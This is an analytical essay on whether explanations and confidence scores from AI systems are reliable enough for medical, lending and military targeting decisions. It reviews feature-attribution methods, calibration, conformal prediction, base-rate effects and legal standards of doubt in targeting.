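Medicine offers the best argument for doing without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still not certain why lithium stabilises mood. Surgeons removed as much tissue as possible in breast cancer because of a convincing theory that clinical trials later showed was false. Doctors often cannot fully explain their own judgements either. If an opaque system detects more disease than one that people can understand, insisting on the second will harm patients. On this view, regulators should require careful tests of a system on one specific task and approve it only for that task.

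One much-discussed neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true of the hospital data, because doctors usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide who needed intensive care would have put asthma patients in danger. Defenders of opaque systems correctly reply that the mistake would lie in using the score for an untested purpose, but an explanation that named asthma could have alerted the hospital to that mistake.

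Wood makes a similar argument about the armed forces. Soldiers need to know when a weapon will work. They can learn this through training without knowing why it works, much as they learn to work with military animals. Wood thinks explanations are mainly useful to designers and troubleshooters. In combat there may be no time to read explanations, and they may lead poorly trained users to think they can handle the system.

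The argument is largely right for the task of foreseeing effects. If the tests closely resemble the intended use, a good test record can be enough without any explanation of the model. A 2025 review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, also finds no compelling case for rejecting all medical AI that lacks explainability, though it does find one against opaque algorithms that act autonomously.

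A system's record is less reliable when conditions change. Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* notes that nobody can test every situation that people and machines may face together. Restricting the system to tested conditions works only if an enemy cannot change them. Otherwise the commander also needs to know what the software depends on.

Duties to judge individual cases raise another difficulty because, as Amoroso and Tamburrini argue, even a weapon that outperforms soldiers on average may make mistakes that a soldier would avoid. Testers have, for instance, tricked image software into mistaking school buses for ostriches. The officer may not need an explanation to catch such an error, since a second camera might expose it more easily. An explanation is worth having if it helps officers catch errors they would otherwise miss, and only trials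 with operators can establish whether it does.

Responsibility is the hardest problem for those who rely on performance alone. Amoroso and Tamburrini fear that a commander could escape blame by pleading that nobody could have foreseen a bizarre error. Kwik replies that a commander who recklessly chooses an unsuitable weapon has caused the violation by that choice. This reply doesn't cover a commander who reasonably trusted a weapon with an excellent record, which then developed a rare fault. Investigators would then have to find out whether the fault came from the training data, a software update or the way someone used the system, which they cannot learn from an accuracy figure.

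A court can question a soldier, compare the answers with other evidence and punish the soldier for a crime, even though human reasoning is also opaque and people often invent reasons afterwards. It cannot do the same with software, so it has to establish which people were responsible for what the software did. Where the law entitles a refused applicant to an explanation, a bank cannot satisfy that right by proving that its model is usually correct.

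## Feature attributions

Feature attributions score the parts of an input. For the officer's truck, the scores usually appear as a heat map that colours the highest-scoring pixels, and for a refused loan, they appear as a list of factors with their scores. Software can produce these scores for almost any finished model, so suppliers can easily offer them as explanations. The meaning of a score depends on how the software calculated it.

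### How software calculates the scores

Gradient saliency measures how much the output would change if one part of the input changed very slightly:

scoreᵢ = ∂f / ∂xᵢ

Here f is the model's output, such as its score for "military vehicle", and xᵢ is one part of the input, such as the brightness of one pixel. The method works poorly when the output has levelled off. If a truck has so many military features that its score is already at the maximum, a slight change to any pixel barely changes it, so every gradient is close to zero.

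Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids this by comparing the picture with a baseline, an input that carries no useful information, such as a black image. The software blends the baseline (b) into the real picture (x) step by step. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies each average by the difference between picture and baseline:

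scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the picture and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built them into a tool for explaining models, SHAP. The features join the input one at a time, and the software notes how much the output changes when feature i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order of arrival:

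φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of the n features that doesn't include i. v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With 20 features there are over a million possible groups, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

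Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the software has to substitute a value. SHAP typically averages the model's output over values from other examples. The choice of substitute can greatly affect the scores. With integrated gradients and a black baseline, the pixels of a black gun barrel all score zero, even if the model relies on them heavily, because the method multiplies each pixel's score by the difference between its value and the baseline's (xᵢ − bᵢ), which is zero here.

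A different baseline can even reverse the sign of an attribution. The refused loan applicant's income of €2,000 earned her 200 points. Her income contributes +200 compared with an applicant who has no income, but −40 compared with an average applicant who earns €2,400 and gets 240 points. Both numbers are correct, but neither is much use to her unless the bank states which comparison it made. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

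### A flag with two causes

Suppose software raises a flag if a vehicle has feature A, a gun barrel, or feature B, caterpillar tracks. This vehicle has both. The output is 1 with the flag and 0 without it, and there are only two orders in which the features can arrive:

| Order | Change when A arrives | Change when B arrives |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | **½** | **½** |

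The tracks alone would raise the flag, so it would stay up even if a later image showed that the barrel was a pipe. But an officer could easily misread A's score as meaning that there would be no flag without the barrel.

Now suppose the rule requires both features. In either order, adding the first feature changes nothing and adding the second raises the flag, so each feature again scores ½. But removing either feature now cancels the flag. The officer would see identical scores for both systems, even though only this second system would drop the flag if the barrel turned out to be a pipe.

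Other methods don't solve the problem. If the software computes the either-or rule as min(1, A + B) and the baseline has neither feature, integrated gradients also gives ½ each. Gradient saliency gives zero to both, which is correct in that slight changes to the features wouldn't affect the output, but it suggests that neither feature matters.

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) argues that a Shapley value measures how much a feature helps make a group of features sufficient for the output. The officer, however, wants to know whether the feature was necessary. A supplier can answer that directly by running the model again without A, without B and without both, and showing the three results.

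### Maps that survive a scrambled model

A heat map that reflects what a network has learned should change when the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this on trained image networks, randomizing the weights layer by layer from the output end. The maps changed for gradient saliency and for Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients at the network's last image-processing layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed the same even when every weight was random.

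In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures, but guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of each object. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training.

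The integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised many of the network's layers, but its pattern of positive and negative scores was unrelated to the original. A reviewer who judged the map by eye could have approved the explanation even though the network was broken.

Later work makes the test less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task. For example, guided backpropagation passed when each picture held several objects and only one determined the label. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still runs the test but drops one of the original similarity measures, because traces of the input can keep that measure high even after randomisation. Failing the test is therefore a reason to suspect a map, but passing shows only that the map depends on the model in some way. Buyers also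 cannot count on larger models to solve the problem (*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, 2026).

### When explanations disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six attribution methods on the same predictions, using four datasets. For a network that sorted news texts by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of their 11 top-ranked words. For photographs, the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, had a correlation of 0.001.

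SHAP did agree with LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of the input. The two methods shared 95% of their top image regions. But both replace parts of the image, so they could also share mistakes.

Of 25 data scientists interviewed by researchers, 21 had run into conflicting explanations. When the researchers showed practitioners such conflicts in a separate study, 86% of the time the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide. A bank with conflicting explanations could pick whichever looked best. To prevent this, it should commit to a method and a baseline before it sees any results.

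Explanations can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that gave the same prediction, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the pairs, at least one of the three most important features was different, and 8% had none in common. An audit might find sex among the top three features of one model but not of another that made the same prediction. Both attributions may be accurate, but under the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment a bank must give the attribution for the model it used to refuse a loan.

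Features that usually occur together make this worse. If nearly every tracked vehicle in the training pictures also has a gun, equally accurate networks can rely on either the tracks or the gun. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, in such cases, no ranking of features can be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally good models and avoid ties. A ranking that meets the first two conditions would sometimes have to report a tie.

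### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, proved the most important negative result. It holds under four conditions:

- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the difference from the baseline.
- The method is linear. If a model merely adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own effect.
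- The feature can vary continuously around the case in question, and the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood.
- The model could be any member of a rich family, able to behave in one way near the case and quite differently elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

Because SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear, a person who sees only their scores cannot reliably tell whether raising a feature would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. In the worst case, the person's chance of recognising a rising output and their chance of recognising a falling one add up to at most 100%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

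A model with one input shows why. Suppose a lender scores applicants by income alone. An applicant with an income of €2,000 gets 70 points, and the baseline average is 50. A complete method must attribute the difference of 20 points to income. But at €2,000, the score could be rising with income in one model and falling in another, after a peak at €1,800. The explanations would be identical, although a small rise in income would help the applicant under the first model and hurt her under the second. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

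The theorem covers the worst case, so individual attributions can still be right. Someone who knows more about the model, for instance that it is a simple weighted sum, can draw sound conclusions from the scores. Gradients also remain reliable for sufficiently small changes. To test the methods in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods such as gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

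Their alternative is to change the input many times and watch the output. A test of about 20,000 runs would detect a model's response to small changes in ten pixels of a watermark more than 90% of the time, and would never report a response that isn't there. This assumes that the output cannot jump abruptly. A certifier usually has enough computing time for this many runs, but an officer with four minutes may not.

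### What newer work has confirmed and repaired

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025, revised November 2026) extended these doubts to other methods in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could treat other cases. For tabular data, they proved that SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, however deep, and that gradients are uninformative if it could be any smooth function. These methods become informative once the user knows that the tree is shallow or that the function changes only gently. A supplier could therefore make an attribution more useful by also proving a limit on how sharply the model's output can change.

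Their result also covers counterfactual explanations, which the Court of Justice suggested in CK's case. A bank can truthfully tell an applicant that she would have been approved with monthly repayments of €200, but without a limit on the model's complexity, she cannot infer whether she would also have been approved at €190.

SHAP has a further fault, which Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, illustrate with a model that has two yes-or-no features:

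| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

When feature 1 is present, the output is always 1, with or without feature 2. Yet for an input with both features, SHAP gives feature 1 a score of zero and feature 2 a score of 0.25. If feature 1 is added first, it raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1. If it is added second, it lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, and the two changes cancel out.

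Létoffé and colleagues' repair redefines v(S) as 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 if they do not, which gives feature 1 all the credit in this example. They compared the new rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure that runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1. The average overlap ranged from 0.84 for a small dataset on iris flowers to 0.0 for pictures of handwritten digits. For complex models, their tool checks the guarantee only against a sample of inputs. The repair also does not change the credit in the flag example, where the barrel and the tracks still get ½ each because each guarantees the flag.

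*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) can separate overlapping causes by holding other variables fixed, but it needs a model of what causes what, which engineers rarely have for the pixels of a photograph. Other repairs aim for consistency, which is useful but doesn't guarantee that an explanation is correct. *GRANITE* (2026) looks for groups of inputs on which different explanations agree, and *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) offers stability guarantees that work with any attribution method.

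None of this protects against bad faith, and a supplier can make explanations look acceptable even when the model's real grounds are not.

### Finding shortcuts during development

Attributions are more useful to developers and reviewers, who can look at many cases and then test what they suspect. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) examined eight networks that recognise military vehicles in radar images. The networks correctly classified 93% to 98% of the test images. The study divided each image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the background, and calculated a Shapley value for each region. The background received 27% to 50% of the credit. The most accurate network relied on the background most, with 50% of the credit going to the background and 27% to the vehicle.

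The test score had hidden the problem because the training and test images showed each type of vehicle against similar ground. Li and colleagues then evened out the background brightness across vehicle types. The background's share of the credit fell, though the larger networks still used its texture. Because shadows are dark in radar images, they used faint noise instead of black as the baseline for missing regions.

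Experiments that alter the images confirm the finding. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reports that when earlier researchers swapped the backgrounds in the same collection of images, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%. Removing the background cut one classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%. The swap is the fairer test, since an image with no background is unlike anything the network was trained on. An army that had bought such a system because of its test score could have found it unreliable on new terrain.

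The follow-up test also shows how much a shortcut matters. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used attribution heat maps to discover that the image model CLIP matched pictures of garbage trucks partly by a text logo in the corner. When they added the logo to every picture, accuracy at distinguishing eight kinds of truck fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. The heat maps alone could not have established that the reliance was real but fairly modest.

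Feature attributions mostly help reviewers find shortcuts they already suspect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Attributions could confirm reliance on the tag or the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for. They worked less well for the blur and could not reliably reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. They also produced false alarms for networks that did not use the artefacts. In a study with 200 participants, people who had not been warned about possible shortcuts failed to detect them with any of the methods, and the heat maps did not reliably help even those who had been warned. A reviewer of targeting software should therefore start with a list of suspected shortcuts, such as yards, snow, tracks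 and camera markings, and collect pictures that contain them.

### Models simple enough to read

Günther and colleagues recount a more radical proposal by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who called in 2019 for an end to explanations of finished black-box models because they can be "misleading and often wrong". The alternative is a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree or the bank's table of points. Lundberg and Lee, whose tool explains complex models, agree that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

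This is a strong option for loans and similar decisions based on a few meaningful facts. An applicant can check the sum, a regulator can see that district affects the result, and nobody has to choose a baseline. A lender that prefers a complex model should have to show that the gain in accuracy justifies losing these advantages.

Images are harder because a single pixel means nothing, and no short rule about pixels defines a gun barrel. *xAI-CV* (2025) describes two compromises. Concept-bottleneck models first detect named concepts, such as "barrel" or "tracks", and decide from those. Prototype models compare parts of the picture with stored examples. An officer could read the last step, "barrel, therefore military", and reject it if the supposed barrel is a pipe. But how the neural network detects the barrel remains opaque. Developers also have to choose the concepts in advance and usually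 label many pictures with them. The model may lose accuracy if they leave out a useful concept.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) instead presents an image model designed so that people can read off how much each patch of the picture contributes. Its maps passed Adebayo's test because they changed greatly when the researchers randomised the model's weights. The maps show where in the picture the evidence lies, but not what the model detected there.

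Requiring a readable model sacrifices more performance when the task involves language. A model that adds up points for individual words is easy to read, but it would give the same score to "the truck carried soldiers, not refugees" and "the truck carried refugees, not soldiers". Such a model may be good enough to sort letters by subject, but it cannot replace a language model that has to follow an argument or summarise a report. Requiring readability for those tasks would in practice rule out the language model.

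### Verdict on the four tasks

**Foreseeing effects before use.** Attributions are worth requiring here because they help identify features the software may be relying on. Reviewers should examine many cases, then test a suspected feature by swapping or removing it. A commander can use the test results as evidence for setting limits, such as keeping the software away from terrain on which nobody has tested it.

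**Judging the individual case.** A heat map alone does not give the officer a sound reason to accept or refuse the yellow box, but it can draw attention to a part of the picture that deserves a closer look. A better display would show how the label changes when the software covers the barrel, the tracks or both.

**Intervening in time.** Attributions fail at this task because the scores describe an earlier image and don't show whether the label would change if a feature disappeared. Running the model again on the latest image is quicker and shows whether the label still holds.

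After a decision, investigators can use feature attributions as leads if they have the original input, model version, attribution method and baseline, but they need to confirm a suspected cause by changing the input and rerunning the model. If the model works by adding up points, a list of those points accurately explains the result to a refused applicant. For other models, SHAP scores alone are a poor basis for telling her what to contest or change.

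## Confidence reports

Heat maps don't show how likely a label is to be wrong. A confidence report addresses this with a number that an officer can read in a second, such as "military vehicle, 87%". Before comparing that number with a legal standard such as "more likely than not", the officer needs to know what it measures and whether it is still accurate in the area where the software is being used.

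### What the score measures

The network divides 100% among the labels the developers supplied. If the choices are "military vehicle", "civilian lorry" and "empty ground", a combine harvester has to be given one of those labels, and that label could also score 87%. A high score therefore doesn't show that the network's training data included anything similar.

The score also concerns the label, but the legal question is whether the truck is a military objective. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) distinguishes the features that make someone or something a lawful target from proxy features that tend to accompany them. A uniform is a proxy, because soldiers are lawful targets as members of the enemy's forces, whatever they wear. The shape of a truck is often a proxy too. If the enemy has sold some of its old army trucks to farmers, the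 software can identify every truck's model correctly and still direct the officer to a farmer's truck.

### Measuring and correcting calibration

To check a score's calibration, for example whether 87% of the labels marked 87% are right, testers run the software on pictures with known answers and sort the results into groups by stated confidence. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE):

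ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × | average confidence in group b − share right in group b |

Here n is the number of pictures and n_b the number in group b. Suppose a test of 1,000 pictures gives these results:

| Stated confidence | Pictures | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 600 | 96% | 88% | 8 points |
| 80–90% | 300 | 85% | 81% | 4 points |
| Below 80% | 100 | 70% | 74% | 4 points |

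The ECE is 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 4 = 6.4 percentage points. But the gap is 8 points in the top group, where officers are most likely to act, so an assessor should ask for the whole table. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) add in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that the ECE depends on how testers define the groups and is unreliable for small test sets.

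A low ECE also doesn't make software useful. On an even mix of military and civilian vehicles, a program that gave every vehicle a 50% chance of being military would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the officer tell them apart. Testers therefore often also report the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a program gets a low score only if its stated confidence is high for right answers and low for wrong ones.

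Developers can correct poor calibration after training. In temperature scaling, the most common method, they divide the network's scores by a constant T before converting them into percentages. They choose the T that best fits a set of held-out pictures with known labels. With T = 2, the truck's scores of 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and "military vehicle" drops from 87% to 67%. The label stays the same, so recalibration corrects no mistakes, but the percentage becomes a better estimate of how often the network is right on pictures like the held-out ones.

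### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single number with a set of possible labels and attaches a guarantee to the set. It works as follows:

1. The developers hold out some pictures with known labels, say 999, that the network did not see in training.
2. For each picture they calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the share the network gave to the correct label.
3. They choose how often the set may miss the correct label, say 5% of the time, and sort the error scores from lowest to highest. The 950th score becomes the threshold. In general its position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of held-out pictures and α the accepted miss rate.
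4. For a new picture, the software displays every label for which 1 minus its share is no higher than the threshold.

If the 950th score is 0.90, the software displays every label with a share of at least 10%. For the officer's truck, with shares of 87%, 12% and 2%, the screen would show "military vehicle or civilian lorry". If the army accepts a 10% miss rate instead, the threshold is the 900th score. If that score is 0.80, a label needs a share of at least 20%, so the officer would see only "military vehicle", a firmer answer that results from the army accepting more errors.

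The guarantee does not depend on how the network works. If the new picture comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its error score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has at least a 95% chance of falling within the first 950 places, and whenever it does, the set contains the correct label.

That 95% is an average over all cases. If 95% of the vehicles are military, software that always displayed only "military vehicle" would meet the guarantee but be wrong about every civilian vehicle. Developers can prevent this by setting a separate threshold for each type of vehicle, so that "civilian lorry" stays in the set for at least 95% of civilian lorries. Even then, nothing guarantees that 95% of the vehicles displayed as only "military vehicle" are military.

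The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions in the field differ from those in the held-out pictures, for example when an army held out pictures from last summer and uses the system this winter. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) acknowledges the same limit for its distribution-free guarantee for language models.

### When 95% becomes 28%

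One change that breaks the guarantee is easy to overlook, because every vehicle can look exactly as it did in the tests. Suppose a detector catches 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones. If m is the share of vehicles that are military, then:

share of flags right = 0.95m / (0.95m + 0.05(1 − m))

| Military share of vehicles | True flags per 1,000 vehicles | False flags per 1,000 vehicles | Flags that are right |
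|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 10% | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 2% | 19 | 49 | 28% |

A supplier who tested the detector on an equal mix of military and civilian vehicles can truthfully report that 95% of its flags were right. In a district where 2% of vehicles are military, 72% of its flags are wrong, even though the detector works just as well. For 95% of its flags to be right there, it would have to flag only about one civilian vehicle in 1,000 instead of one in 20.

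The phrase "rate of false positives" can hide this problem. Wolf first uses it for the share of non-targets that the system flags, which is 5% in this district, and later for the share of flagged people or objects that are not targets, which is 72% here. A contract or legal review should specify which rate it means.

The difficulty largely did not arise with older weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent. The ICRC warns that these limits are now loosening.

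### What the officer's display should show

A display that showed "military vehicle, 95%" in this district would mislead the officer about how reliable the label is, and judging that reliability is part of verifying a target. If the score was calibrated on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles and only that proportion has changed, the software can correct the score. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The district has one military vehicle for every 49 civilian ones, so the corrected odds are 19 to 49, a probability of 28%.

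The correction depends on an estimate of the traffic, which may be poor. If the true military share is 1%, only 16% of the flags are right, and if it is 5%, half of them are. An adequate display for the truck might therefore read:

- Possible military vehicle, unconfirmed
- About 28 in 100 such flags in this district are right (plausible range 16 to 50)
- Based on an estimate that 2% of vehicles here are military, three days old
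- Picture resembles the test pictures
- Not assessed: who is using the truck, and who is near it

An officer in a hurry could read the first two lines and call up the rest. At 28%, the truck is more likely civilian than military, so the flag justifies looking further but not treating the target as verified.

If a second detector with the same error rates also flags the truck, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, the odds rise by another factor of 19, which brings the probability to 88%. Two programs that examine the same blurred image will probably make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than a radio intercept or a ground observer would add. Sari cites a Danish rule that calls for several types of intelligence, preferably independent of one another.

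### When the pictures change

Seasons, cameras and terrain also change, and no simple formula corrects for these changes. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier findings that calibration can deteriorate even when a model keeps part of its accuracy. The displayed confidence score may then become unreliable before anyone notices more wrong labels.

Roschewitz and colleagues studied realistic changes of this kind, such as medical images from new scanners and wildlife photographs from new places, by training 420 models on eight tasks. Models adapted from large, broadly trained ones were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. Combining several models also improved calibration. For a single model, adding a few unrelated pictures to the recalibration set helped most. But improving calibration under changed conditions often worsened it under the original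 ones, and some methods designed for such changes did no better than simpler ones.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports more encouraging results for newer image models. Under a severe real-world change, their calibration error was substantially lower than on familiar pictures, while older models' error rose. This can happen if a model is underconfident on easy pictures and harder ones bring its accuracy down to its reported confidence. The model's calibration does improve, but that doesn't mean it makes fewer mistakes.

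These results make a supplier's choice of model relevant to a legal review, but none comes from a battlefield, where a model could misidentify disguised vehicles with high confidence.

### Noticing unfamiliar pictures

A network's confidence shares must add up to one even when the picture shows something outside its categories, such as a combine harvester, so developers often add a separate monitor for unfamiliar inputs. Some monitors measure how far the network's internal representation of a picture is from those of the training pictures. Others flag pictures that the network classifies with low confidence. Both kinds can fail if the network has learned only the features that distinguish army trucks from lorries. It may represent a harvester by its tracks, which puts the harvester close to the army trucks and leads the network to classify it as one with high confidence.

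How well a monitor works also depends on what has changed. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly in a simple moon-landing simulation. Corrupted sensor readings and abrupt changes of conditions were easy to detect. The best detector for a stuck control measured how unusual the craft's state was. A different detector did best when the craft began to respond differently to its controls, but it took time to raise the alarm. A simulated moon lander is much simpler than a drone over a town, so a buyer should expect a supplier to list the changes a monitor has caught, those it has missed and how long detection took.

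In aviation, EASA asks for software to warn users when it is operating outside the conditions it was tested in. Even if targeting software does this, an officer should treat a missing warning as weak evidence that the picture falls within those conditions.

### When a language model states its confidence

If a language model summarises intelligence about the truck, an officer can ask it for a confidence score. The model produces that number as text, by the same process that produces the rest of its answer.

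ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some required arithmetic or spatial reasoning, while others asked for facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875:

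0.25 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.25 − 0)² = 0.1875

The models scored between 0.103 and 0.367, and five of the 15 did worse than this honest guesser. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Newer models have since replaced those tested, but the spread is a reason to test each model separately. The worst performer was one of its maker's most recent models at the time, and it gave almost all its answers a confidence either near 25% or above 80%.

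Calibration also varies with difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A model that is well calibrated on average could therefore still be overconfident about the ambiguous vehicles the officer most needs help with. Small models, which armed forces might prefer because they can run on a vehicle or a drone, are particularly badly calibrated. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

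The models often contain better information about an answer's accuracy than their stated confidence conveys. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identified one pattern of internal activity that tracks whether an answer is right and another that tracks the stated confidence. The similarity between the two patterns was below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The stated confidence is therefore not faithful, and an officer shouldn't treat it as a measure of the model's own evidence.

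Developers can obtain a better number in other ways, such as using the probabilities that the model assigns to its next words. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that these probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones substantially better than the stated confidence does. *Binary Agreement* proposes a method based on agreement between answers. When the test questions were in a different language from the calibration questions, this method had a calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the word probabilities. The percentage looks the same to the officer whichever method produced it, so a buyer should ask which one was used.

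### Whether a threshold can settle the legal question

If the display is well calibrated and corrected for local traffic, an army could order its officers to reject every truck scored below, say, 80%. Additional Protocol I provides no such figure. It requires armies to presume, in case of doubt, that a person is a civilian and that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not in military use. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, report that the states negotiating the protocol did not settle how much doubt is too much.

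Sari shows that national standards differ. Norway requires that a target be more likely lawful than not, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Britain gives the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is substantial. The United States requires an honest, good-faith belief based on more than speculation. Only the Norwegian standard translates readily into a number, just over 50%.

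Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, expects AI to compel armed forces to be more precise. Software cannot apply a word like "doubt" until somebody turns it into a value. Vestner gives 80% certainty as an example and sets the minimum at 50%, because below that uncertainty exceeds certainty. The threshold could vary with the target, the situation and the likely harm to civilians.

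There is a good practical case for setting a minimum confidence figure in writing. The same figure applies to a tired officer and a rested one, and a lawyer can examine it before anyone fires. The software needs some cut-off to decide when to draw a yellow box, and if commanders and lawyers don't choose it, an engineer may choose it for them. Sari gives the example of weapons like the Israeli Harpy, which searches an area for enemy radars and attacks those that match its library. Before launch, people set how certain a match must be.

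Wolf illustrates the choice with an example in which 99% of the people who match every feature on a list are lawful targets, but only half of all lawful targets match every feature. An army that requires a full match makes few mistakes but misses half its targets. If it accepts a 90% match, it finds more targets but also flags more civilians. Wolf discusses this in connection with Lavender, a system that, according to a disputed report in *+972 Magazine*, rated residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. Measured error rates at least allow a commander to weigh the alternatives. For every 200 people flagged, halving the share of wrong flags spares 20 people from being wrongly flagged if that share is 20%, but only one if it is already 1%.

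The main objection to a fixed figure is that the required certainty depends on what is at stake. Sari considers the search for one misconceived, and Schmitt and Schauss argue that attackers may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. They express this as a comparison between the value of the intended effect, multiplied by its probability, and the harm of a mistaken attack, multiplied by its probability. If the strike would destroy the truck equally surely in either case, and destroying a military truck would certainly achieve the intended effect, the comparison simplifies to:

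p > H / (V + H)

Here p is the probability that the truck is military, V the value of destroying a military truck and H the harm of destroying a civilian one. If H is nine times V, p must exceed 90%. If V is three times H, p need only exceed 25%, so the flag that was right 28% of the time would justify attacking a truck that is probably civilian.

Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying their formula mechanically, and nobody can measure V or H on a common scale. But the example also shows a weakness in the idea behind the formula. An attack at 28% would violate Norway's standard, fall below Vestner's minimum, and be hard to reconcile with a presumption of civilian status. The legal scholar Adil Haque, whose work Schmitt and Schauss discuss, avoids this result by requiring at least a reasonable belief that the target is lawful, and more certainty as the military stakes fall. His approach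 is better because a target's value can then never justify attacking someone who is probably a civilian.

A threshold is hard to set for proportionality for a different reason. An officer could be 99% sure that the truck carries a rocket launcher and know that 12 people are standing beside it, and still have to judge whether their deaths would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Computer tools already estimate casualties, and Vestner expects armed forces to quantify excessiveness too if they use AI for these assessments. A policy note from the Dutch think tank HCSS (2025) warns that such tools may reduce proportionality to a calculation and displace legal and ethical judgement. An estimate of 12 deaths is useful to a commander, but a program that also rated those deaths acceptable would be applying a value judgement that somebody had made earlier, perhaps about a very different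 situation.

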